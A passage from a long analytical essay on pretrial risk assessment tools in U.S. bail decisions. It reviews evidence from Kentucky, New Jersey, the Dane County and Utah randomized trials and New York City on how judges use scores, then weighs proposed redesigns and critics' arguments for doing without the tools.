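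According to The Intercept, Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the law found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges were returning to their earlier practices.

Jail use changed even less. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the share of people with low or moderate scores who were released, including those who paid, rose from 63 to 67 percent. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37 points. Many of the people who no longer had to pay would apparently have found the money and gone home anyway, so the change left them better off but did little to reduce the jail population.

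Both figures compare Kentucky before and after a law that was part of a larger package meant to reduce incarceration, so other changes could account for some of the rise. The formula seems a less likely explanation for the fading, because The Intercept reports that when Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, the switch had no effect on how many people courts released or on racial disparities.

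### What a recommendation adds to a score

Risk scores existed before the 2011 law added recommendations, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effects of the two. Judges saw only the label (low, moderate or high), not the number. Defendants with 13 and 14 points were nearly identical, but 13 was labeled moderate and 14 high, and after June 2011 the moderate label came with a recommendation against money bail.

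Suppose that before the law, judges set no money bail for 30 percent of people who scored 13 and 20 percent of people who scored 14. The label explains that gap of 10 percentage points. If the shares after the law were 45 and 20 percent, the gap would be 25 percentage points, and the recommendation would explain the additional 15.

Some judges had not been looking at the labels before the law required them to, which complicates estimating the effect of the recommendation. Albright examined the line between low and moderate scores, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cut-off.

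If a score works only by informing judges, a recommendation that contains no new information should have no effect. Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame for mistakes, because the legislature now shared it when someone they released committed a crime. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since judges may simply have wanted to obey the law. It does show that "adopting a tool" can mean quite different things, and that courts that give judges a score without a recommendation should probably expect less change.

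In a 2019 study reported by The Intercept, Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black, so defendants with the same score could receive different bail. Stevenson thinks judges treated a moderate label as close to low for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

### Places that changed several things at once

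Supporters of the tools usually cite New Jersey as their success story. An opinion article in The Hill says that risk assessment contributed to a dramatic fall in the number of people detained there. But when New Jersey began using the PSA statewide in 2017, it also nearly ended money bail, allowed judges to order preventive detention, and set time limits for trials. Comparing the state before and after 2017 therefore shows the combined effect of all these changes. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would need a similar state that made the same legal changes without adopting a tool.

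The same article reports that detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted risk assessment. This before-and-after comparison also doesn't show that the tool caused the change, but it is a reason not to credit the tool for the fall in detention in New Jersey.

Pooling many such studies doesn't remove the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review in which Viljoen and others pooled 22 studies and found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. A cut of that size would lower a jail rate of 30 percent to about 21 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

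### The trial in Dane County

A randomized trial avoids the problem because chance alone decides which cases come with a score. Researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a bail hearing chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the PSA report only in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial.

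Seeing the PSA report raised the judge's rate of agreement with its recommendation from 69.9 to 75.5 percent. The judge set cash bail about as often with the report (26 percent of cases) as without it (25 percent), but the report changed who got it. The judge's use of cash bail fell from 15 to 11 percent when the PSA recommended a signature bond and rose from 43 to 52 percent when it recommended cash bail.

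A court might accept no change in the amount of cash bail if judges were now setting it for the right people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether they were by counting two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature bond who then caused trouble, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have. Nobody can observe which cash bail was needless, but random assignment lets researchers compare total mistakes with and without the tool.

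Suppose cases are randomly assigned so that a judge handles 1,000 without scores and 1,000 with them, and sets cash bail in 250 of each. Of the 750 people released in each group, 120 miss court in the group without scores and 110 in the group with them. If 200 people in each group would miss court when released, the judge set cash bail for 80 of them without scores and 90 with scores. The judge therefore set cash bail needlessly for 170 people without scores and 160 with them. Adding the people who were released and missed court brings the total mistakes to 290 and 270. If 220 people in each group would miss court instead of 200, the totals would be 270 and 250. The difference is 20 either way, because randomization makes the unknown number who would miss court the same, on average, in both groups.

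In the real trial, the judge's error rate did not change significantly when the report was available. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that this was true across race and gender.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, with or without the PSA report, the judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA's recommendations alone would have, when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent arrest. A large language model's decisions were also worse than the judge's.

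When most people behave well, a method that recommends cash bail more often will tend to make more mistakes in this comparison, even if it ranks people accurately by risk. The PSA's framework recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judge. The result is therefore good evidence that the county's framework was too harsh, but weaker evidence that the scores ranked people worse than the judge did.

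### The trial in Utah

A much larger trial ran in four Utah counties, where judges decided alone from a paper file. Imai and colleagues report 9,855 cases, one per person, with the PSA included in randomly chosen files. Utah judges were far harsher than the tool. According to the study, they set cash bail in 52.7 percent of cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent with it, even when the tool recommended release on recognizance. Those figures are evidently shares of all cases in each group, rather than only those in which the tool recommended release, so they make the gap look smaller than it was.

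The correct rates follow from the rest of the data. Without the PSA, the judge and the tool agreed on release in another 13.3 percent of cases, so the tool recommended release in 66.0 percent in all. Judges set cash bail in 52.7 of those 66.0, or 80 percent. With the PSA, they set it in 46.1 out of 64.1, or 72 percent. (A few of these people were held without bail.)

The score therefore led judges to release about 8 more of every 100 people recommended for release, but they still refused to release 72. The table compares the two trials, using rates calculated from the published figures.

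| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the tool recommended release without cash | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Cases in which the judge released without cash | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the tool did not | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
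| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose by about 6 percentage points in both trials, but the effects differed. The tool recommended release for about two-thirds of people in each place. The Dane County judge was already more lenient than that, so the score shifted cash bail from some people to others. The Utah judges were much harsher, so almost all of the changes there were toward release, and about 53 more people per 1,000 arrested avoided cash bail.

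In the Utah study, about 17 percent of people whose judges had a PSA score were arrested again within two years, compared with about 16 percent of people whose judges had no score. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Giving judges the score in Utah therefore led to noticeably more release without cash bail and no clear rise in arrests, a better result for the tools than Dane County's.

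The trial does not show how many more people went home, because some people given cash bail paid it and some released on recognizance stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. It also does not show which part of the PSA report mattered. The report listed the person's past cases as well as the scores and a recommendation, and judges may simply have found it convenient to have that history without searching for it online.

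### Would full adoption do more?

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a weakness of randomizing case by case. The Dane County analysis treats each case as separate, but one judge handled all of them and saw a score in only half. Judges like to be consistent, so a judge who decides half the cases without a score may stick to the old routine and ignore the score even when it is there. The trial would then understate the effect of giving the judge a score in every case.

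Raji and Liu also model judges who stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, or after noticing too many wrong predictions. Either response would make a trial's result depend on design choices such as the threshold for "high risk". The objection also applies to the Utah trial, where the same judges worked with and without scores. It shows that the trials could be misleading, but not that they were. Kentucky's experience is a reason for caution about hoping that tools would do more if all judges used them. The law there told every judge to consider the score and recommended no money bail in most cases, and the effect still faded.

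### New York City, 2021 to 2023

New York City's tool estimates only whether a person will come back to court. Staff interview people before the first hearing, score them from 0 to 25, and give the judge, prosecutor and defense one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, "consider all options", or not recommended for release on recognizance. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases.

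| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judge followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |

In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time. For gun and other weapons charges they followed the recommendation in only 11 percent of cases. Yet New York law does not let judges set bail because they think someone is dangerous, and people charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court. Of those the tool recommended for release and judges let go, 92 percent attended every date. (Judges may have held the less reliable ones, so the rate for everyone could be somewhat lower.)

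The tool recommended release for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with a violent felony. Of those it recommended for release, judges released 26 percent of the Black people, 32 percent of the Hispanic people and 43 percent of the white people. When Goh and colleagues compared people with similar charges, records and living situations, the gap between Black and white people shrank from 17 points to 9. Judges were giving extra weight to past convictions, warrants and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. Mayson had warned about this double counting, which here fell more heavily on Black defendants.

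The remaining 9 points are not a measure of prejudice, since the data did not include the exact charge or what the prosecutor asked for. The study also has no comparison group of judges without scores, so it does not show that the tool changed anything. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not have looked at the recommendations at all. A judge who releases most people charged with misdemeanors will usually agree with a tool that recommends releasing most of them, even if she doesn't read its recommendations.

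### What if judges followed the tools more closely?

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, compared judges who usually follow a tool with judges who seldom do. They found that 15 percent of judges followed the tool's release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who rarely follow the tool did so more often, more people could be released with no effect on public safety.

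Reoffending did not rise, which fits the finding by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang that detention has no net effect on future crime. A judge who follows a tool's recommendation may not have been influenced by it. If a tool recommends release for most people, a lenient judge will appear to follow it and a strict one will appear to go against it, even if neither has read the score. In New York, for example, Bronx judges were among the most likely to follow a recommendation to release people, but they were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice. RAND's estimate is good evidence about what would happen if strict judges became more lenient, but it supports the tool itself only if stronger advice would make those judges more lenient.

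### Why judges set scores aside

Judges have more to lose from releasing a defendant than from detaining one, because everyone can see the mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have been harmless. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), one judge says the worst nightmare is letting someone out on a lower bond who then hurts someone. Judges in one of the counties studied had a rule of staying out of tomorrow's newspaper.

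Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. He found that judges used scores selectively. They cited a score when it supported a decision they might have to defend. When the score didn't support their decision, they said "despite" the score and gave their own reasons. One judge dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on an old record. In a hearing Esthappan watched, the same judge overrode a low score for a man accused of a felony battery involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

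Either of those overrides could be right, and the tools' designers say they want judges to use discretion. But a score that judges cite only when they agree with it adds authority to their decisions without changing them. Esthappan stresses that judges used scores to justify punishment, although one also admitted citing a low score when a victim wanted the accused locked up. Another said he relied on the score when he had no time to read the file, so scores may have the most influence when judges can't check them.

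Interviews rely on judges' descriptions of themselves, which can be unreliable. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. In Kentucky, the median judge followed the law's recommendation of no money bail for only 37 percent of the people it applied to.

Local rules also weaken the scores' effect. Each county converts PSA scores into recommendations through its own matrix and can add exceptions for serious charges, as San Francisco did. New York's tool requires a better score to recommend release for a violent felony than for a misdemeanor, though its designers had no evidence that people charged with violent felonies return to court less often. For people in its middle category, the recommendation is to consider every option, which gives judges no guidance. In most places, judges who ignore a recommendation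 face no consequences.

More changed when Kentucky took the decision away from judges and automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not change significantly.

### Scores in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that fear of the newspapers is not the whole explanation, since the volunteers in them have no press coverage to fear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's prediction. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score reduced false alarms for both Black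 and white defendants, but the score's influence differed by race for high-risk defendants.

Volunteers in such experiments only predict what will happen. A bail judge must also decide how much a risk matters compared with a defendant's job or children. A risk score at the top of the file could make judges worry more about risk without making them better at estimating it, and a study that measures only predictive accuracy would miss this. This may have happened in the Dane County trial, where the judge set cash bail more often for people the PSA rated as higher risk but made as many mistakes as before.

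### What the two sides conclude

Critics see the small effects as a reason to stop using the tools, arguing that if a tool rarely changes decisions, courts have spent years of effort on it for little gain. According to The Intercept, many advocates would prefer a system much like the one Robinson and Koepke propose, in which jailing someone requires substantial effort.

Defenders of the tools blame the judges. Goh and colleagues want New York to train its judges in what the tool measures and regularly send them information about its results. The American Constitution Society argues that changing how judges get and keep their jobs would give them better reasons to carry out reforms. Albright's finding suggests that it could also help to give judges a clear recommendation, so that they don't bear all the blame for a decision.

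Small effects also count against some of the critics' fears. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges defer too much to the tools, and in Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing, the scores' influence declined over time. *Judging Risk* finds that Virginia judges vary widely in how they use the scores. If judges mostly ignore a tool, its errors can't do great harm, although a racial gap in how often they ignore it is a separate harm.

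Stevenson doubts both accounts. She told The Intercept that there is "probably not a lot of low-hanging fruit" in reducing incarceration without increasing crime. Her view is hard to reconcile with the simulated gains in New York City or with RAND's estimate, but it would explain why better information alone has achieved so little.

The two trials suggest that if courts made the recommendations binding, cash bail in Dane County would rise from about 25 to 36 percent of cases, and more of it would be needless. In the four Utah counties, it would fall from about 82 to 35 percent. The tool used the same formula in both places, so whether judges should defer to it depends at least as much on how harsh they already are as on how well it predicts.

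## Could a different definition or a narrower use escape the objections?

In most of those studies, a tool estimated the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest, and judges could act on the estimate or ignore it. The claim that every feasible tool is too flawed must also hold for designs and uses that few courts have tried. Reformers and researchers have proposed several, including scores that courts can use only to release people, tools that identify what would help a defendant, and tools that estimate the effect of each decision.

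### Scores that can only release people

Nearly all the experts who contributed to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2019) agreed that the tools were not ready to help judges detain people without an individual hearing. The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, nevertheless thought it might be reasonable to use scores to release more people automatically.

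This use largely meets the objection that most high-risk flags are wrong. Suppose the invented court automatically releases the 700 people who score 1 to 3 for failure to appear and brings the other 300 before a judge. Of the 700, 75 would miss a court date, or 11 percent. Of the 300, 225 would have come to every hearing, and they lose about a day waiting for the judge, which is much better than weeks in jail. Courts could do this now, because their existing scores are good enough for it.

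Because violence is rare, few of the people a tool leaves unflagged are arrested for it. In the invented court of 1,000 people, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 left 891 unflagged, and police arrested 18 of them, or 2 percent, for violence. The rate for all 1,000 was 3 percent, so releasing everyone without a tool would have been almost as safe per person.

Any county would add exceptions for serious charges, as many already do in their matrices. Its rule would then look much like Robinson and Koepke's proposal to release people automatically based on their charge. The score would still matter for someone with a clean record and a fairly serious charge, because a rule based on charges alone might detain that person.

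Racial inequality would remain, but it would do less harm. In the two hypothetical groups with different arrest rates, 26.7 percent of the people in Group A who would stay out of trouble would have to wait for a hearing, compared with 10 percent in Group B. The judge at that hearing would also know that the person had failed the automatic test, unless the court kept the score out of the file.

The larger difficulty is keeping such a score to its intended use. Robinson and Koepke quote a statement by Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, that courts should use risk assessment "only to inform release conditions" and not as a basis for detention, but they report that several places have tied scores to detention anyway. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, describes how this can happen. After police rearrested several people whom New Jersey courts had released on gun charges,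 the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their score. The state later added more offenses. In 2017 the federal immigration agency ICE changed its tool to recommend detention in every case.

A legislature could prevent some of this by forbidding judges to cite a score as a reason for detention. Robinson and Koepke would use a score only to suggest that a hearing might be needed. Such a law would need no new data. Prosecutors could not undo it just by asking the courts, though a legislature could repeal it after a notorious crime.

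### Tools that look for what would help

A risk score doesn't show why someone is likely to miss court. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) want researchers to use data to find out what lowers people's risk instead of predicting what individuals will do. They argue that a bail decision is an intervention, since it changes what happens to the person afterwards. A judge therefore needs to know which conditions would work, as well as whom to release.

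Their history of risk assessment shows how designers moved away from this question. In the 1920s, professionals interviewed people to choose their treatment. From the 1970s, designers used statistics to find fixed factors, such as age and criminal record, that predicted new crimes. Later tools added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use. The PSA resembles the tools of the 1970s because a court could not help a person change any of its nine factors.

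Adding changeable facts to a formula isn't enough to show what works, because a fact can predict an outcome without causing it. In an example that Barabas and colleagues borrow from other researchers, intensive policing may cause both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment would then predict arrest, and a tool might list it as something to treat, but counseling people out of their resentment would not reduce arrests. To learn what works, researchers have to change one thing at a time, preferably in a randomized trial.

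The reminder trials are a good example of this approach, and a court does little harm if it texts someone who would have come anyway. But rides and text messages don't help a court decide whether a person who has threatened a former partner can safely go home tonight. The evidence on most kinds of help is also thin. Barabas and colleagues cite a large survey which found that only 16 percent of criminal justice interventions had been tested in randomized trials. They contrast this with medicine, where nobody would expect to sell a new drug without such trials. Some people object that randomized trials withhold help from a control group of vulnerable defendants, but nobody knows whether an untested program helps.

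Courts would also have to ask people about their lives, and the answers could be used against them. Unstable housing is a reason to offer help, but judges in New York City treated it as a reason not to release people. Interviews also let staff influence the result. Green cites a study in which officials played down risk factors for members of minorities accused of minor offenses but interpreted the facts harshly for people accused of violent or sexual ones. New York denied one man parole after a staff member answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary problems, although he had gone ten years without an infraction.

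Four of the five people who proposed this repair later signed *Technical Flaws*. Barabas (2020) went further and called for "embracing an abolitionist worldview", which suggests she had come to think that giving the tools a better purpose was too small a change.

### Estimating what each decision would do

A judge who sets cash bail because of a high score is assuming that bail will prevent the arrest. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that drops this assumption. It would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each of four types:

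| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

An ordinary risk score does not distinguish the preventable type from the hopeless type, because police would arrest both if released without cash bail. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have a 20 percent risk. The first contains 20 preventable and 80 safe people, so giving everyone cash bail would cut arrests from 20 to none. The second contains 20 hopeless, 10 backlash and 70 safe people, so cash bail would raise arrests from 20 to 30. Both groups would get the same risk score. The backlash type is plausible, since Barabas and colleagues cite research finding that high bail increases later offending.

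The court also has to decide how bad each result is. Suppose it counts each arrest as 1 unit of harm and each use of cash bail as 0.1. In the first group, release causes 20 units of harm and bail causes 10, so bail is better. In the second, release causes 20 and bail causes 40, so release is better. Now suppose the court adds 0.15 units of regret for each person who got cash bail but would not have been arrested without it. The first group has 80 such people, which adds 12 units to bail's total and raises it to 22, so release is now better for both groups.

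Nobody can see which type a person is, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues need two assumptions to get around this. One is that the harm of what happened and the harm of what would have happened add up, with no extra weight on particular combinations. The court then needs only two figures for each group: the arrest rate with cash bail and the arrest rate without it. If both rates are 20 percent, a group of 100 might contain 20 hopeless and 80 safe people, or 20 preventable, 20 backlash and 60 safe people, but the total harm is the same. Under this assumption, however, a court could not give extra weight to cases where jailing someone drives them to crime.

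The other, more demanding assumption is that among people with the same recorded facts, those who got cash bail are no different, on average, from those who didn't. It would fail if, for example, judges set cash bail because they noticed a packed suitcase that the record didn't mention. The assumption is plausible in Utah, because judges decided from a paper file and the researchers had the same file. The researchers used a language model to turn the officers' sworn descriptions of each arrest into data. The assumption would be much less plausible in a court where judges question the accused, so the method suits courts where judges have the least information. The method also needs enough people both with and without cash bail, and Utah judges released fewer than one in four without it.

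Imai and colleagues used the framework to re-evaluate the PSA with data from their Utah trial, not to build a triage score. They tried many values for the harm of bail, the harm of an arrest that happens despite bail, and regret. As the value assigned to the harm of bail increased, judges did better with the PSA over a wider range of the other values, which is unsurprising, since the PSA had made them more lenient. Adding a little regret generally widened the range further, but adding more had a weaker effect. At some values, it was unclear from the data whether judges did better with the PSA or without it.

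The researchers also looked for the best simple rule based on at most two yes-or-no questions about each person. Under some value judgments, that rule would require substantially less cash bail if missed court dates that happen despite bail were counted as harm. An ordinary risk score leaves out those missed dates, so a county that relies on one has made a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

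This change answers the objection that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, but the outcomes are still recorded arrests and missed court dates. Cash bail can also look preventive only because people who can't pay stay in jail, where they can't miss court or be rearrested.

### Printing the odds beside the label

A more modest fix is to keep the existing scores and tell judges what they mean. The Partnership on AI points out that someone reading a five-point scale may take the top level to mean a risk of 80 to 100 percent. In the federal courts' tool, only 35 percent of people at the top level missed court or were arrested again. Robinson and Koepke give the same group an 83.5 percent chance of success. They seem to count only rearrests as failures, and the difference shows that a rate is of little use unless judges know which outcome it measures.

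Labels that give the actual numbers might make people more lenient. Robinson and Koepke cite a Pew Charitable Trusts survey in which at least two-thirds of Americans, after seeing the numbers, supported releasing people whom tools often label moderate or high risk. For the PSA's top group, the label might read "74 of 100 people with this score succeeded on release". But judges, unlike survey respondents, have to worry about press coverage of their decisions.

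National rates can be misleading for a particular county. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that some places using the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in the data used to build the tool. If the usual rate is 3 percent and a county's is 0.3 percent, a violence flag with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 means a risk of about 0.8 percent in that county, compared with 8 percent at the usual rate. If the county flagged 100 people a year, it would see about one violent arrest among them, so it would need many years of records to report a reliable figure of its own.

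The Partnership on AI also wants every prediction to come with a range. A judge told that someone has a 60 percent risk should know whether the tool's data support a range of 55 to 65 percent or 30 to 90 percent. Statisticians can easily calculate such a range for a group of people with the same score. The Partnership also asks for one for each individual, which is probably impossible in the sense a judge would want because, as Imrey and Dawid showed, one outcome per person isn't enough to determine how much risk varies within a group. A more useful range would show how much the estimate changes when designers correct the data for bias in different ways.

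Written warnings are less effective than numbers. In the 2016 sentencing case, Wisconsin's highest court required reports containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning about the score's limits. The Partnership fears that judges will stop noticing a long warning that appears on every report. Better labels correct the exaggeration in "high risk", but they don't make an arrest a better measure of danger.

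### The data that nobody has

None of these repairs solves the problem with the records, which is the critics' best argument against every feasible tool. The Partnership on AI addresses it in the first of its ten minimum requirements. The others cover bias, separate scores for separate outcomes, clear explanations, uncertainty, user training, public control of policy choices, openness to research, the right to challenge a score, and regular outside audits. The PSA partly meets several of them, with its public formula and separate scores. But the Partnership knew of no tool that would meet properly set standards on all ten, and thought that meeting the first would require major new data collection.

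The first requirement is that the data measure what the tool claims to predict. For tools meant to predict crime, the Partnership suggests weighting arrest records with an independent source, such as the national survey of crime victims. If surveys showed that police make an arrest for half of assaults in one district and a quarter in another, designers could count each assault arrest in the second district twice. But the survey can't supply such weights for drug offenses, and it provides too little data on single neighborhoods. The Partnership adds that researchers would first have to agree on a way to check whether the weights were right.

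Some of the Partnership's experts oppose the tools because they doubt that anyone could collect such data. Others hope it can be done, and the group reached no consensus on whether it could ever be just to detain someone on the basis of a tool without a hearing. When some of the Partnership's members tried to work out how many people would be jailed under California's law, they could not find adequate data even on who was already in jail awaiting trial.

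The data gap is therefore a strong reason against any tool that is presented as a measure of danger and used to detain people. It is a weaker reason against a tool that can only be used to release people or offer them a ride to court, because errors in the records then do less harm.

### Would a better tool still do harm?

Green writes that making actuarial tools fairer and more accurate is "unlikely to reduce these tools' fundamental harms". He judges reforms by whether they make incarceration less central. He takes this standard from the prison abolition movement, which aims to gradually replace prisons with other responses to harm.

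He finds three faults in the tools by that standard. They guarantee nothing, because their effect depends on officials who mostly have reasons to be harsh. They treat risk as a trait of the individual, so the obvious response to a high score is to restrain that person rather than, say, improve housing or health care. And a careful procedure for choosing whom to jail makes the jailing itself look legitimate.

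Green cites the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 as a warning. Congress wanted to reduce racial disparities by limiting judges' discretion, so it had a commission write sentencing guidelines. Power moved to prosecutors, who choose the charges, and both incarceration and racial disparities rose. Green draws a similar lesson from the mathematics of fairness. If past oppression has given two groups different arrest rates, treating people with equal risk equally will perpetuate the inequality. He concludes that the remedy has to change the conditions that produce those rates.

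The claim about legitimacy is the hardest to test. Esthappan's interviews give it some support, since judges cited scores when the scores helped them defend a decision to punish. But some of Green's own evidence points the other way. He reports that judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from the tool 85 percent of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. A defense lawyer in that court could use a score to argue against jail. The tools also did not create preventive detention or make money bail respectable.

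Green's objection is weakest against a score that can only release people, though he could answer that such a score still marks everyone else as suitable for jail. Someone who shares his aim of abolishing prisons may reject the score for that reason, but someone who only wants fewer people in jail has to weigh the possibility that it would slow larger reforms against the chance to release people now.

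### Who has to prove what?

Wang and colleagues want the people who deploy a tool to carry the burden of proof. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. Searching 387 articles, reports and web pages, they found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones to study. They tested each for seven flaws:

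- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome differs from what people care about.
- The past cases differ from the new ones.
- Human behavior is hard to predict.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- People can't effectively challenge their scores.
- People can game the system.

They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. For COMPAS, their pretrial example, they found concrete evidence of every flaw except gaming. Because the flaws come from the method itself, they conclude that all such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They say a developer who can't give good answers to a list of 27 questions should not go ahead.

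The PSA avoids some of these objections. Wang and colleagues say their criticism applies less strongly to models simple enough to resemble handwritten rules, and a defense lawyer can check the PSA's arithmetic on one sheet of paper. A defendant also can't easily game a score that comes from his criminal record, whereas COMPAS asks people whether they agree with statements about beating others up. The other five flaws apply to the PSA much as they do to COMPAS.

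Wang and colleagues illustrate what is wrong with the method by imagining a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a statistical test of each teenager's accident risk. Rich neighborhoods do better on the test, families can't plan, and teenagers who fail don't know why. The example is persuasive, but the test replaces a clear rule that treats everyone of the same age alike. At a bail hearing, the score is usually used alongside a judge's guess. The example therefore supports simple release rules over scores much more than it supports judges over scores.

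The burden-of-proof argument has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues start from the principle that anyone who exercises power over others must justify it. That principle also applies to a judge who jails someone after a five-minute look at a file. If neither the judge's decisions nor the tool's can be justified, the principle doesn't tell a county which to use. They partly accept this, writing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either shares its shortcomings or causes other serious harm.

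Defenders of the tools argue that refusing an improvement also harms people. In the Utah trial, about 53 more people per 1,000 avoided cash bail when judges had the PSA. If a similar county arrests 10,000 people a year and waits five years for a tool that meets all ten of the Partnership's requirements, about 2,650 people would get cash bail who would otherwise have avoided it. In a county like Dane, where the judge was already more lenient than the tool, waiting would do almost no harm. The public defenders and defense lawyers who backed the tools in 2017 made a similar argument. In a passage quoted by Green (2018), they said concerns about racial bias should "guide protocols" for using the tools, not deter courts from using them.

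Chohlas-Wood (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*. He notes that several reforms in New York City have stalled, including the closure of the Rikers Island jails, which looks certain to miss its legal deadline. He argues that reform requires overworked staff to gather and weigh more information, and that hiring enough people to do it would cost too much. Chohlas-Wood, who also led the Santa Clara reminder trial, is making a case for technology in justice reform generally, not for bail scores. His argument still bears on them because careful hearings for everyone, which many critics want, need a lot of staff. One answer, from Robinson and Koepke, is that releasing most people automatically would free judges' time for the remaining hearings.

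Some reformers see options between adopting and refusing. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* (2026) offers help to courts considering AI, but warns that adoption often happens "without real conversations about values and intention".

Much of the disagreement is about what a tool should be compared with. The Partnership on AI distinguishes between testing whether a tool improves on current practice and testing whether it improves on the other reforms a place could adopt. Participants in its discussions widely preferred the second, harder test, but accepted the first where politics or a legal mandate rules out the other reforms. A county can run the first test itself by giving judges scores in randomly chosen cases, as the Utah courts did. For the second, it needs to know what happens in places that release people without any score.

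## What happens when courts do without the tools?

A court that drops its risk tool still has to decide which arrested people to release. In the traditional method, the judge estimates the risk and usually sets a bail amount based on it. Another method presumes release for everyone except people charged with one of a short list of serious offenses. The most demanding method is a full hearing, at which prosecutors must prove that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and a defense lawyer can respond.

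Many critics of the tools want a presumption of release combined with full hearings. The civil rights statement *Pretrial Risk Assessments* would require prosecutors who want to detain someone to show by clear and convincing evidence that the person is likely to flee on purpose or, where state law allows detention for danger, poses a credible danger to a specific person. Existing tools predict only broader outcomes, but a judge at a hearing can at least consider evidence about these specific risks.

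The evidence on these alternatives is less direct than it looks, because most of the places that reformers cite never gave up their tools.

### Judges who rely on their own estimates

The two randomized trials suggest that the effect of returning to judges' discretion depends heavily on the judges. Without scores, the Dane County judge released 75 percent of people without cash bail, while the Utah judges released 18 percent.

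In 2017 Connecticut ended cash bail for misdemeanors, except in domestic violence cases and for people whom a judge considers a serious risk. It has kept money bail for most felonies. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports research by the Vera Institute of Justice on the results. About 3,500 people were in jail awaiting trial in June 2026, compared with a monthly average of 3,600 in 2019. The headline slightly understates the decline, since the average was just under 4,000 in 2016, the year before the law passed. But most of that decline came before 2019.

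Vera blames high bail and long stays. The median bail in Connecticut is $50,000, ten times the median in the other states it studied, and the median stay is 42 days. The number of people in jail for missing court also seems to have risen, from about 180 on an average day in 2019 to 311 in 2026. (Whiting describes these as daily bookings, but that can't be right if, as the article also says, only 2,000 people were booked for missing court in 2024 and 2025.)

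Connecticut has its own statewide tool, though, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice's undated survey *National Tools*. If judges still use it, the state's experience shows that a score does little to restrain judges who set high bail.

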